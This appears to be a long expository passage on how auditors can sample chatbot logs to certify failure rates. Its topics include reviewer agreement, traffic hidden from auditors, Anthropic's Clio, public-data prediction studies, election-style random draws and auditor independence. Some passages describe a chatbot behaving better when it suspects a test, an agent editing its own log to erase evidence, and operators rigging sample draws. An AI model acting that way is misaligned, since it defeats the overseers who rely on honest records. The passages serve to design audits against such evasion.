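Simple agreement can look much better than it is when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 1% of conversations and agree on 99% of all conversations. They must then both flag 0.5%, while each flags another 0.5% that the other passes. Of the conversations that at least one of them flags, they agree on only a third. Tian and colleagues use *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

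κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two reviewers each flag 1% of items and agree on 99% of all items. If they had flagged at random, they would agree 98.02% of the time, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) / 0.0198, or about 0.49. Pinterest treats a low kappa as a sign that a policy is ambiguous or that reviewers need training. A high kappa doesn't mean the labels are right, since reviewers who misunderstand the policy in the same way will agree.

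A clearer definition sometimes settles a disagreement over a label. When Pinterest changes a policy, its specialists relabel the gold set under the new wording, which shows how many labels changed although the content didn't. Many of the grader's false positives are also borderline under the policy. An auditor who compares failure rates over time therefore has to keep the definition fixed or relabel some of the old sample.

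If reviewers still disagree, the auditor can estimate how often they object instead of assuming a true label. Let q_i be the share of a defined pool of reviewers, such as 50 named clinicians, who would call conversation i a failure. The average of q_i over the log is the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer would call a randomly chosen conversation a failure, and the sample can estimate it without bias. But an average of 1% could mean that every clinician objects to the same 1% of conversations, or that one clinician in ten objects to each of 10% of them. The auditor can distinguish these cases by assigning two random reviewers to each sampled conversation. Both reviewers would object to 1% of conversations in the first case and to about 0.1% in the second.

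### Harms that no transcript shows

Reviewers can miss harm that a single transcript doesn't show. In a conversation about chest pain, a reviewer may see sensible advice and a grateful user, even though the user left out a symptom, delayed seeing a doctor and ended up in hospital. Other harms are spread over several accounts, or fall on someone who never used the chatbot, such as a person whose private messages a user pasted into it.

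If reviewers can't recognise such a harm from the transcript, they are as likely to flag a harmless conversation as a harmful one, so r equals f in the formula. The measured rate is then f whatever the true rate is, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would divide by zero. Even if the best available experts labeled the entire log, their labels wouldn't show how common the harm is.

The auditor needs evidence from outside the log. For a coding agent, the auditor could run the programs it wrote for a random sample of tasks. For medical advice, the auditor could contact a random sample of users a few weeks later and ask what they did. Some won't reply, and users who were harmed may be less likely to, so the auditor has to make assumptions about what happened to those who don't. Without such evidence, a certificate should state its limit as a limit on the share of conversations that reviewers would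 judge to be failures from the transcript.

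## Traffic that auditors may not see

Some of a chatbot's conversations are unavailable to reviewers because the operator has promised not to read them or has already deleted them. If 3,000,000 of the month's 10,000,000 conversations are unavailable, an auditor can still draw a perfect random sample from the other 7,000,000, but the certificate then covers only those.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic left out

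Conversations can be missing from the sampling frame for several reasons. Some users refuse to let the operator use their data, and others use temporary chats, which the service doesn't save in their history. Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the operator doesn't keep their conversations. Other contracts allow storage but restrict analysis, which can exclude company accounts and API traffic. Users also delete conversations, so a log closed at the end of the month may already be missing some.

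For most of their experiments on forecasting a new model's behaviour, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. They also left out conversations with file attachments, because their software couldn't process them. They say their rates best represent the traffic that remained. An auditor using such a sample would miss a failure that occurs only with a certain kind of damaged file.

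Anthropic has excluded different traffic for different purposes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) published results only for the free and Pro versions of the company's Claude chatbot, excluding business and API customers. For safety investigations, Anthropic also analysed part of its API traffic, but not that of certain organisations with zero-retention agreements. Its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, now includes API traffic, and Anthropic (2026) gives separate monthly results for it. An auditor therefore needs a list of the exclusions for the particular sample and the number of conversations each one removed.

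### Worst-case bounds

Let f be the visible share of the log, v the failure rate in the visible part and h the rate in the hidden part. The overall rate is

θ = fv + (1 − f)h.

Suppose 30% of the conversations in the log are hidden from auditors, and 0.2% of the visible ones are failures. The visible conversations contribute 0.7 × 0.2% = 0.14% to the overall failure rate. The hidden ones contribute nothing if none are failures and 30% if all are, so the overall rate lies between 0.14% and 30.14%.

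Labeling more of the visible conversations doesn't narrow this range. Even if reviewers labeled all 7,000,000, two logs with the same visible part could still have overall rates of 0.14% and 30.14%.

Worst-case bounds are useful when the hidden share is smaller than the limit the auditor wants to certify. If the log were missing only 5,000 conversations, or 0.05% of traffic, the auditor could count them all as failures and still certify an overall limit of 0.1%, provided failures in the visible part made up less than 0.05% of traffic. Showing this would take about 6,000 clean labels, twice the usual number for a 0.1% limit.

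### Meng's identity

Hidden conversations probably don't all fail, and the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity in 2018 that shows how the error depends on what sets them apart. Let R_i be 1 if conversation i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let y_i be 1 if it is a failure and 0 otherwise. The average of R_i y_i over the log is the share of all conversations that are both visible and failures. Dividing it by f gives the visible failure rate v. The covariance of R and y is that same average minus fθ, so

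v − θ = Cov(R, y) / f.

A covariance is the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. These are √(f(1 − f)) for R and σ for y, which gives

v − θ = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The error therefore depends on how strongly visibility is related to failure, how much of the log is hidden, and how much the labels vary. The identity holds exactly for any log, regardless of how the conversations arose.

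A simple random sample of n conversations has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting the two errors equal gives the size of the random sample that would do as well as labeling the whole visible part:

n = f / ((1 − f)ρ²).

If auditors can see 70% of the log and the correlation is 0.005 in either direction, n is 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.000025), or about 93,000. Seven million correctly labeled conversations would then give an estimate no more accurate than one from about 93,000 conversations drawn at random from the whole log.

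A correlation as small as 0.005 is easy to reach and can mislead an auditor. If the visible conversations fail at 0.2% and the hidden ones at 0.25%, the correlation is about −0.005 and the overall rate is 0.215%. An auditor who treated the seven million visible conversations as a random sample of the log would report a 95% interval from about 0.197% to 0.203%, which excludes the true rate.

When failures are rare, even the worst correlations look small. Suppose the log contains 10,000 failures, a rate of 0.1%, and all of them are hidden. The visible part then contains no failures, but the correlation is only −0.048.

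For a sample of 3,000, the hidden traffic may cause less error than random sampling does. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the standard error is 0.08 percentage points, while the error from a correlation of 0.005 is about 0.015 points. But labeling more conversations reduces only the sampling error. The auditor also can't use the identity to correct the estimate, because calculating ρ requires labels for the hidden traffic.

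### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

Auditors could assume a limit on how much more often hidden conversations fail than visible ones. If hidden conversations fail at most five times as often, their failure rate is at most 1%, and the overall rate lies between 0.14% and 0.44%. Auditors cannot confirm the factor of five from visible traffic, because people may choose temporary chats for sensitive questions, and companies may use the API for tasks that consumers never attempt.

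Another option is to estimate the failure rate of hidden conversations from visible ones that resemble them. Suppose 20% of the visible conversations are long and fail at 0.6%, while the short ones fail at 0.1%, for an average of 0.2%. The operator can't show the auditor the hidden conversations but knows from their recorded lengths that half are long. If hidden conversations fail as often as visible ones of the same length, their rate is 0.35% and the overall rate is 0.245%.

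Survey statisticians use a more general version of this method to correct volunteer surveys. Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased machine learning for combining probability and nonprobability survey data*, combine two samples. Sample A is a random sample of the population that records only background characteristics, x. Sample B is self-selected, but records both x and the outcome y. In an audit, A could be a random sample of the whole log with only the length, language and product of each conversation, and B the visible conversations with their labels. The estimate of the population average is

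(1/N) × [Σ m(x_i)/π_i (over A) + Σ (y_i − m(x_i))/b(x_i) (over B)],

where m(x) is a model's prediction of the outcome, π_i is the known chance of entering A, and b(x) is the estimated chance of entering B.

Like the difference estimator, this method makes predictions for the population and corrects them using observed errors. But the auditor must estimate the chances used in the correction instead of setting them. The estimate still approaches the true average if either m or b is right. Seaman and colleagues also prove that flexible machine-learning models can be used to estimate both m and b, if the models improve quickly enough as the samples grow and no model is applied to its own training data.

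The method assumes that, among conversations with the same x, visibility is unrelated to failure. It also requires every kind of conversation to have some chance of being visible, since b(x) can't be zero. A blanket exclusion of enterprise conversations breaks the second condition if x includes the customer's contract, because none of them can enter sample B and no weighting can make up for their absence. Leaving the contract out of x makes the formula usable, but it then assumes that enterprise conversations fail as often as consumer ones of the same length and language.

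To test such assumptions, the auditor needs some labels from the hidden part. The operator could ask the users behind a random sample of hidden conversations for permission to review them. If 80% agreed, only 6% of the log would remain unknown. If the conversations reviewed with permission also failed at 0.2%, the worst-case upper bound would fall from 30.14% to about 6.2%, ignoring sampling error. Asking permission doesn't help with conversations that the operator has deleted.

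### Clio and classification without a human reader

The operator can also have a language model label conversations and release only the totals. Anthropic built Clio to study usage this way. A model answers questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, following instructions to leave out private details. The software converts these answers into lists of numbers, groups similar ones, and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model then writes a title and summary for each group, and a final check removes summaries that contain private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, so the whole log of 10,000,000 would have cost about $4,900 at 2024 prices.

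Anthropic tested Clio's privacy protection on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the originals contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. After the first step, about 1.5% did, and the automated check found none in the final summaries. These results are empirical. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee such as *differential privacy*, which limits how much one person's data can change what is published. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final check, and lets a few authorised employees trace results back to accounts.

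To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one. On a second set, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%, although they attribute part of the drop to lower-quality test data and overlapping categories. For 200 real conversations, people's ratings of how concerning each one was had a rank correlation of 0.84 with a model's ratings.

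These figures don't include the false-positive rate, which an auditor of rare failures needs. Clio's privacy rules also remove rare events. With a minimum group size of 50, for example, the results would omit a failure that occurred ten times in a sample of 100,000. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic later also used Clio for economic research. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), the first Economic Index started from about a million conversations over seven days and kept those about work. In spring 2026, the company let outside researchers design their own studies. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI-evaluation non-profit METR each received results from about 250,000 conversations without seeing the conversations themselves.

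Anthropic found that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside groups therefore tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected a wording problem. The appendix also warns that if a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will find one, so the results overstate how often things go wrong. Every question that asks about problems should allow the answer "nothing notable".

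Before releasing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users, and they couldn't. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that this audit was not demanding enough. The three researchers recovered private details from up to 65% of the invented medical chats they targeted on their own copy of Clio.

OpenAI took a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study of consumer use. Software removed personal details from a sample of over a million conversations, and language models then classified the messages by topic and purpose, so the researchers never read them. The researchers linked usage to people's occupations in a secure environment that released only totals for groups of at least 100 users. They also checked the classifier against human labels on WildChat messages, and it agreed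 well on whether a message concerned work but poorly on whether the user seemed satisfied. The study excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of model training, so even a fully automatic method did not sample from all consumer traffic.

If customers allow it, an automatic grader can narrow the worst-case bounds considerably. Suppose a grader flags 0.4% of the 3,000,000 hidden conversations, and the operator releases only that percentage. If the grader catches at least half of all failures and wrongly flags at most 0.3% of good conversations, the label-error formula puts the hidden failure rate between 0.1% and 0.8%. The overall rate then lies between 0.17% and 0.38%, compared with an upper bound of 30.14% without the grader. The auditor can measure the grader's error rates on visible conversations, but must assume they aren't much worse on hidden ones.

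### Twenty million ChatGPT logs in court

Sometimes a court decides how much outsiders may see. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and wanted ChatGPT logs to learn how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million, and the publishers accepted that number. The sample came from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 that OpenAI still held. It excluded business and API traffic.

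OpenAI then wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations relevant to the case. It argued that 99.99% of the conversations in the sample were irrelevant, and that releasing complete conversations would expose the private lives of people who weren't involved. In November 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She refused to reconsider in December, and district judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. The judges recognised that users had privacy interests, but thought that the reduction to 20 million conversations, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access protected them adequately. Wang also held that conversations without any of the publishers' text could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

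Both arguments make sense statistically. If OpenAI's percentage were exact, only 2,000 of the 20 million conversations would be relevant, so the publishers would receive 9,999 private conversations for each one they could use. But a keyword search could miss conversations in which the chatbot had paraphrased an article. To estimate how often a search misses relevant conversations, someone has to examine some that it didn't select. A smaller random subsample of those would have served this purpose while exposing fewer people, though the estimate would have been less precise.

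### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Researchers without access to private logs can use WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to the publication of their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A random sample from WildChat represents only the conversations in WildChat, but OpenAI could measure how misleading it is by comparing it with private data.

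Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations, replaced the last reply in each with one from a newer model, and used an automatic grader to count several kinds of misbehaviour. They did this for three GPT-5-series models and compared the results with the rates in ChatGPT's production traffic. They express the error as a factor, so estimates of half and twice the true rate both have an error of 2. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production conversations. At an error of 2.44, an estimate of 10 cases per 100,000 replies could mean a true rate of about 4 or about 24.

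Using the WildChat results to pick the better of two models also gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is evidence of a real signal, but an auditor who relied on it would pick the wrong model more than a third of the time.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. For 95% of the predictions, the error was at most a factor of about 11. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents and tools, such as lying about tool use, the errors of predictions from WildChat were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. This is unsurprising, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

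A model's private reasoning helps a grader recognise deception, but outside researchers usually can't see it either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that developers have better access to representative conversations than outside auditors, and suggests that better public datasets could narrow the gap. Currently, only developers can measure how much a public dataset differs from their own traffic, and even OpenAI compared against filtered traffic. The factor of 2.44 therefore doesn't show how well WildChat would predict failures in temporary chats, file uploads or enterprise accounts.

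## Who draws the sample and how the draw can be checked

Outsiders who read a certificate need to know that the 3,000 conversations behind it were drawn at random, but they can't tell this from the conversations themselves. Suppose 0.2% of the conversations in the log are failures and the operator's automatic grader has already found them. About one in 400 random samples will contain none of these failures. The operator can therefore try different *seeds* (the starting numbers for a random number generator) until one gives a sample with no failures. That sample will probably look representative, with the usual mix of languages, lengths and topics, but the certified limit of 0.1% on the failure rate will be false.

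### Three ways to divide the work

The certificate depends on assumptions about the log, the chances of selection, the draw and the labels. The table shows which of these assumptions the public must take on the developer's word.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can vouch for | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| The developer selects and labels | Nothing | The log, the chances of selection, the draw and the labels |
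| The developer draws, an outsider labels | The labels | The log, the chances of selection and the draw |
| An outsider draws from a list the developer has already fixed, and labels | The chances of selection, the draw and the labels | The completeness of the log |

Meta, YouTube and Pinterest draw and label their own samples. Barnett reviewed YouTube's method but couldn't repeat a draw, because he had no access to the company's data.

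Having an outsider only label the sample adds limited assurance, because the developer still controls the draw. If the developer tried 400 random seeds to find a favorable sample of 3,000 conversations, careful reviewers can establish that those 3,000 are fine but learn little about the other 9,997,000. When privacy rules forbid outsiders to read conversations, it may be useful to have an outsider draw the sample and the developer's staff label it. Outsiders can then check the draw but not the labels.

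### How election officials make a draw that anyone can check

Election officials have a similar problem, because the losing side may not trust the people who counted the votes. In a *risk-limiting audit*, people examine randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong.

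Lindeman and Stark's simplest method starts with a score of 1. If the reported winner got 60% of the vote, each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.18, and each ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. The audit stops when the score exceeds 9.9. If the reported winner actually got only half the votes, the multiplier averages 1, so by Ville's inequality the score has at most about a 10% chance of ever rising above 9.9. If the winner did get 60%, the audit takes 120 ballots on average, almost regardless of how many people voted. They calculate that about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where voters cast 13.7 million ballots.

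Colorado has audited every election this way since 2017, and the Colorado Department of State reports that no audit has found a discrepancy caused by a malfunction of the voting system. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) prescribes these steps:

1. At least 32 days before the election, the state publishes the risk limit. For the most common type of audit, it can't exceed 5% in a statewide contest.
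2. Each county keeps a *ballot manifest*, which lists its batches of ballots, the number of ballot cards in each batch and the container that holds them. The county has to maintain this list independently of the voting system and store the ballots in sealed containers.
3. On the tenth day after the election, the county uploads the manifest with its *hash*, a short code computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file would almost certainly give a different hash. Most counties also upload the voting system's record of each ballot.
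4. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at an open meeting, which gives a random seed of at least 20 digits.
5. A published program converts the seed into a list of ballots to examine. Anyone can run the program and get the same list.
6. Audit board members from different parties check the seals, retrieve the ballots and record the votes. They continue until they meet the risk limit or have counted everything.

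The counties upload their files before anyone rolls the die that sets the seed. An official who knew the seed before uploading could work out which ballots the audit would examine and correct only those records.

Lindeman and Stark prefer rolling a die to less formal methods because observers can't verify that an official who picks ballots "arbitrarily" gave each one the same chance, or that someone mixed slips of paper thoroughly. Lindeman and Stark recommend a physical source of randomness with several contributors, because one honest contributor can then foil an attempt to rig the draw. In an audit in Merced County, California, four people each supplied two digits of the seed. Homan (2026) reports in *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* that Georgia had twenty people roll one die each in May 2026.

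### The same steps for a log of conversations

An auditor could copy most of this procedure. Before the month ends, the auditor would publish the definition of a failure, the sample size, the confidence level and the limit to be certified. The confidence level replaces the risk limit, and 95% confidence corresponds to a risk limit of 5%.

When the month ends, the operator numbers the 10,000,000 conversations and computes a hash of each. It gives the auditor the list of hashes and publishes a single hash of the whole list. The operator adds a secret random string to each conversation before hashing it so that outsiders can't confirm guesses about short conversations.

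Then people roll dice in public to create the seed. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a program computes

position = (SHA-256(seed, k) mod 10,000,000) + 1,

where SHA-256 is a public function that converts any text into a number of up to 78 digits, and "mod" takes the remainder after division. The program skips repeated positions and stops when it has 3,000 different ones. The operator hands over the conversations at those positions, and the auditor checks each one against its hash. If the operator can't produce a conversation, the auditor counts it as a failure.

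As a rough equivalent of Colorado's use of both parties, the operator and its critics could each appoint half of the reviewers, with rules for settling disagreements. A full count isn't practical, since one reviewer labeling 200 conversations a day, 230 days a year, would need about 217 years to read the log. An auditor who finds too many failures therefore has to refuse the certificate or continue sampling under a rule fixed in advance.

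Election audits include a check that the record itself is complete, which has no counterpart in audits of AI traffic. Voters mark paper ballots, which exist independently of the software that counts them. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) describes *compliance audits*, in which officials compare the ballots with registration records, the lists of people who voted and the logs of who had custody of the containers. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence of this kind, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) also lists a known total number of ballots among the assumptions that officials must verify by other means.

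A chatbot has no independent paper record. The operator's software writes the log, and the operator makes the list from it. The published hash shows only that nobody changed the list afterwards. If the operator deleted 20,000 failed conversations before computing the hash, the certificate would be wrong even if the dice, the draw and the labels were all faultless.

Small omissions can invalidate the result. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), the most efficient election audits can lose their guarantee when the manifest misstates batch sizes by about the same proportion as the winning margin. A chatbot audit faces a similar risk when the missing share of traffic is about as large as the limit on the failure rate.

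Election auditors can use an imperfect manifest if they have an upper limit on the number of ballots. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, draw numbers up to that limit, and when they can't find the ballot for a number, they treat it as the worst possible ballot for the reported winner. They prove that this makes the audit more cautious than it would have been with a perfect manifest. The upper limit can come from the number of signatures in the polling books. They doubt that any method would work without such a limit.

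An AI auditor would also need a count of conversations from outside the log. Suppose the log lists 10,000,000 conversations and a trustworthy record shows that there were at most 10,050,000. The auditor could count the 50,000 missing ones as failures and, after finding no failures in a sample of 3,000, certify a failure rate of at most about 0.6%. But the obvious records, such as bills and server statistics, usually belong to the operator too.

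Outsiders could still make cheating harder. If the operator had to publish a hash of its new conversations every hour, it would have to delete failures within the hour, before most of them had been discovered. An auditor could also have 3,000 conversations with the system through ordinary accounts and later look for them in the list. Finding them all would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of conversations like these were missing. An operator that deleted only failures might still pass this test, because few of the auditor's conversations would be failures.

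### Why it helps to draw after the system has responded

The auditor draws the sample after the chatbot has answered. The chatbot may have classified some conversations as likely tests, but it had no information about which ones the auditor would select, so it could not have behaved better in just those.

Suppose a chatbot treats 5% of its ordinary conversations as possible tests and never fails in those, but fails in 1% of the rest. The failure rate across the log is 0.95%. A random sample estimates that rate without bias because every conversation has the same chance of selection, whether or not the chatbot treated it as a possible test. A developer's test set would show no failures if the chatbot always recognised it as a test.

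This protection covers only the choice of cases. An operator that knows auditors will examine the March log can run a more cautious model that month, so the sample will be accurate for March but March will be unusually good. The auditor could counter this by choosing the month at random after the year ends, if the operator has kept every month's log. An agent with permission to edit its own log could also remove evidence before the operator closes the log.

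Researchers disagree about how much such samples help. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies and believes auditors must find a way to sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research non-profit Transluce, is unconvinced by human evaluation of randomly sampled interactions because it doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is correct for a closed log, which contains only failures that have already occurred. Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits before release are particularly necessary for some high-risk or rare scenarios, while audits after release evaluate how the system behaved.

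### What laws and pledges allow in late 2026

To draw its own sample, an auditor needs access to the operator's list of conversations. California's governor signed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a company to commission an audit, so an auditor can draw from production logs only if the company agrees. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 will require auditors who assess compliance with state law to register from 2029, and will forbid them to evaluate their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organizations.

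A third law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Unless the rules specify who draws the sample, an operator could comply by handing the auditor conversations it chose itself.

Newsom also ordered a report on stronger rules, and the state published it in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its proposals, including mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that auditors would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. The proposals have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. An auditor with access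 to a model can ask it new questions, but needs access to the log to sample past conversations. The governor's summary doesn't list log access among the proposals.

At the federal level, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump in September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives auditors no enforceable right to production logs.

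Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. If those teams can query production traffic, the evaluators might be able to draw a sample themselves, but the pledge gives them no legal right to do so. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement.

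The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a right of access, but it gives that right to public authorities. High-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, must record events automatically. Their providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, give authorities access on a reasoned request, and monitor the systems after release. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028. A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, and event logs need not contain whole conversations. According to NPR, the Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them.

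### Auditors who want to be invited back

An auditor who needs the company's permission to enter has a reason to be lenient. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* also quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

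Some of these ties are already visible. Accenture, the consulting firm whose evaluators Anthropic is embedding, also promotes Anthropic's products to companies under a separate business relationship. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, although it takes no other payment from them. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free credits for METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's own agents. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls embedding evaluators alongside staff a recipe for "cultural capture".

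Companies can also limit what auditors find by limiting their time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days to test an OpenAI model before its release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. An audit of a closed log doesn't have to be finished before a release.

Several proposed remedies would weaken the company's control over its auditor. Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter favouring evaluators with full editorial control, and they suggest giving several groups the same access as a company's safety staff. California's experts recommend that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill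 switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

These remedies have limits. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, points out that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it.

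A public seed makes the audit depend less on the auditor's integrity, because the auditor can't choose which conversations to examine. An auditor eager to please the company could still label failures leniently. To guard against that, the operator could keep the sampled conversations so that a second team, paid by someone else, can relabel a random subset without seeing the first team's labels.

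## From last month's traffic to next month's

Suppose the auditor correctly labels all 10,000,000 conversations in last month's log and finds 10,000 failures. That month's failure rate is exactly 0.1%, with no sampling error. Next month's rate could still be zero or 50%. The operator might fix the bug behind most of the failures, or release a model that gets half its answers wrong.

### Enumerative and analytic studies

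In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975), the statistician W. Edwards Deming used complete counts like this one to distinguish two kinds of study. A study is *enumerative* if people will act on the material in the frame, as when a buyer tests a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. It is *analytic* if they will act on the process that produced the material, in order to improve later output. A research station's comparison of two wheat varieties is analytic because the choice affects future harvests, and the wheat grown in the trial hardly matters. Examining every unit in the frame answers an enumerative question, apart from errors of measurement, but Deming calls the result "still inconclusive" for an analytic one.

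Deming had been making this argument for decades. In *Some thoughts on statistical inference* (Deming, 1941), he pointed out that even if a factory tested everything it made last month, it would have only a sample of what the same machines might have produced. According to the Deming Cooperative, he wrote a 1953 paper to show what happens when people confuse the two uses of data.

The certificate is enumerative because it describes only the closed log, and its 5% risk of error comes from the random draw of the sample. Deming thought nobody could calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study, which is used to predict future results, because past data don't reveal future conditions. When an airline wrote to him that nine of its new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing under all conditions, he asked how past tests could cover every condition the aircraft would meet later.

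He still thought prediction was possible. A railway that carried iron ore found, over two years of tests, little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of ore per car. Its engineers and accountants used the result because their knowledge of the railway made them confident that it would hold the next year. Statistical theory could not predict the correlation. An auditor who wants to calculate a limit on next month's failure rate also needs a premise from outside the sample, and the limit depends heavily on the premise used.

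### A process that stays the same

An auditor can treat both months' traffic as outcomes of one unchanging process, the superpopulation of model-based inference. Deming and Stephan (1941) took this view of censuses in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, describing a census as a complete inventory for its date but only a sample when people use it to generalise or decide what to do. Hartley and Sielken (1975) proposed a two-step version, in which the process produces the population and the statistician then samples from it. Rubin-Bleuer and Schiopu Kratina (2005) made this version mathematically rigorous in *On the two-phase framework for joint model and design-based inference*.

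Let μ be the failure rate that the process would produce in the long run. The error in using the sample to estimate μ has two parts:

sample rate − μ = (sample rate − log's rate) + (log's rate − μ).

The random draw determines the size of the first part, and the process determines the size of the second. Rubin-Bleuer and Schiopu Kratina show that under mild conditions the two are nearly independent in large samples, so the auditor can add their variances. To calculate the second variance, the auditor has to assume that at least some cases arise independently of each other.

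If every conversation fails independently with probability 1%, the second part is negligible. Its standard error is 0.003 percentage points for a log of 10,000,000 conversations, compared with 0.18 points for the sampling error of 3,000 labels. But the failure rate may also change over time. Suppose it varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points around 1%. The average over 30 days then has a standard error of 0.5/√30, or about 0.09 points, and next month's average varies by the same amount. Even an auditor who had labeled the entire log could predict next month's rate only to within about 0.25 points at 95% confidence. With 3,000 labels, the margin would be 0.44 points for next month's rate, compared with 0.36 for the rate in the closed log.

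The usual survey formula omits this variation because it treats the 30 days as fixed. Graubard and Korn (2002), in *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys*, warn that with cluster sampling such formulas can greatly understate the variability of the process, even when the sample is a small part of the population. A better sampling design doesn't reduce this variation. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, compare several designs and note that the process contributes the same variance under all of them.

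Berk and Freedman's objection to imaginary populations has less force here than it did for the shelter, because next month's log will exist and the auditor can check the prediction against it. The prediction's weak point is its assumption that the process stays the same. Deming called a process stable, or in statistical control, when its results behave like numbered chips drawn from a well-stirred bowl. The quality-control pioneer Walter Shewhart wanted at least 100 readings before judging whether a process had reached that state. At one reading a day, that takes over three months, and by then the operator may have changed the model.

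### Exchangeable months

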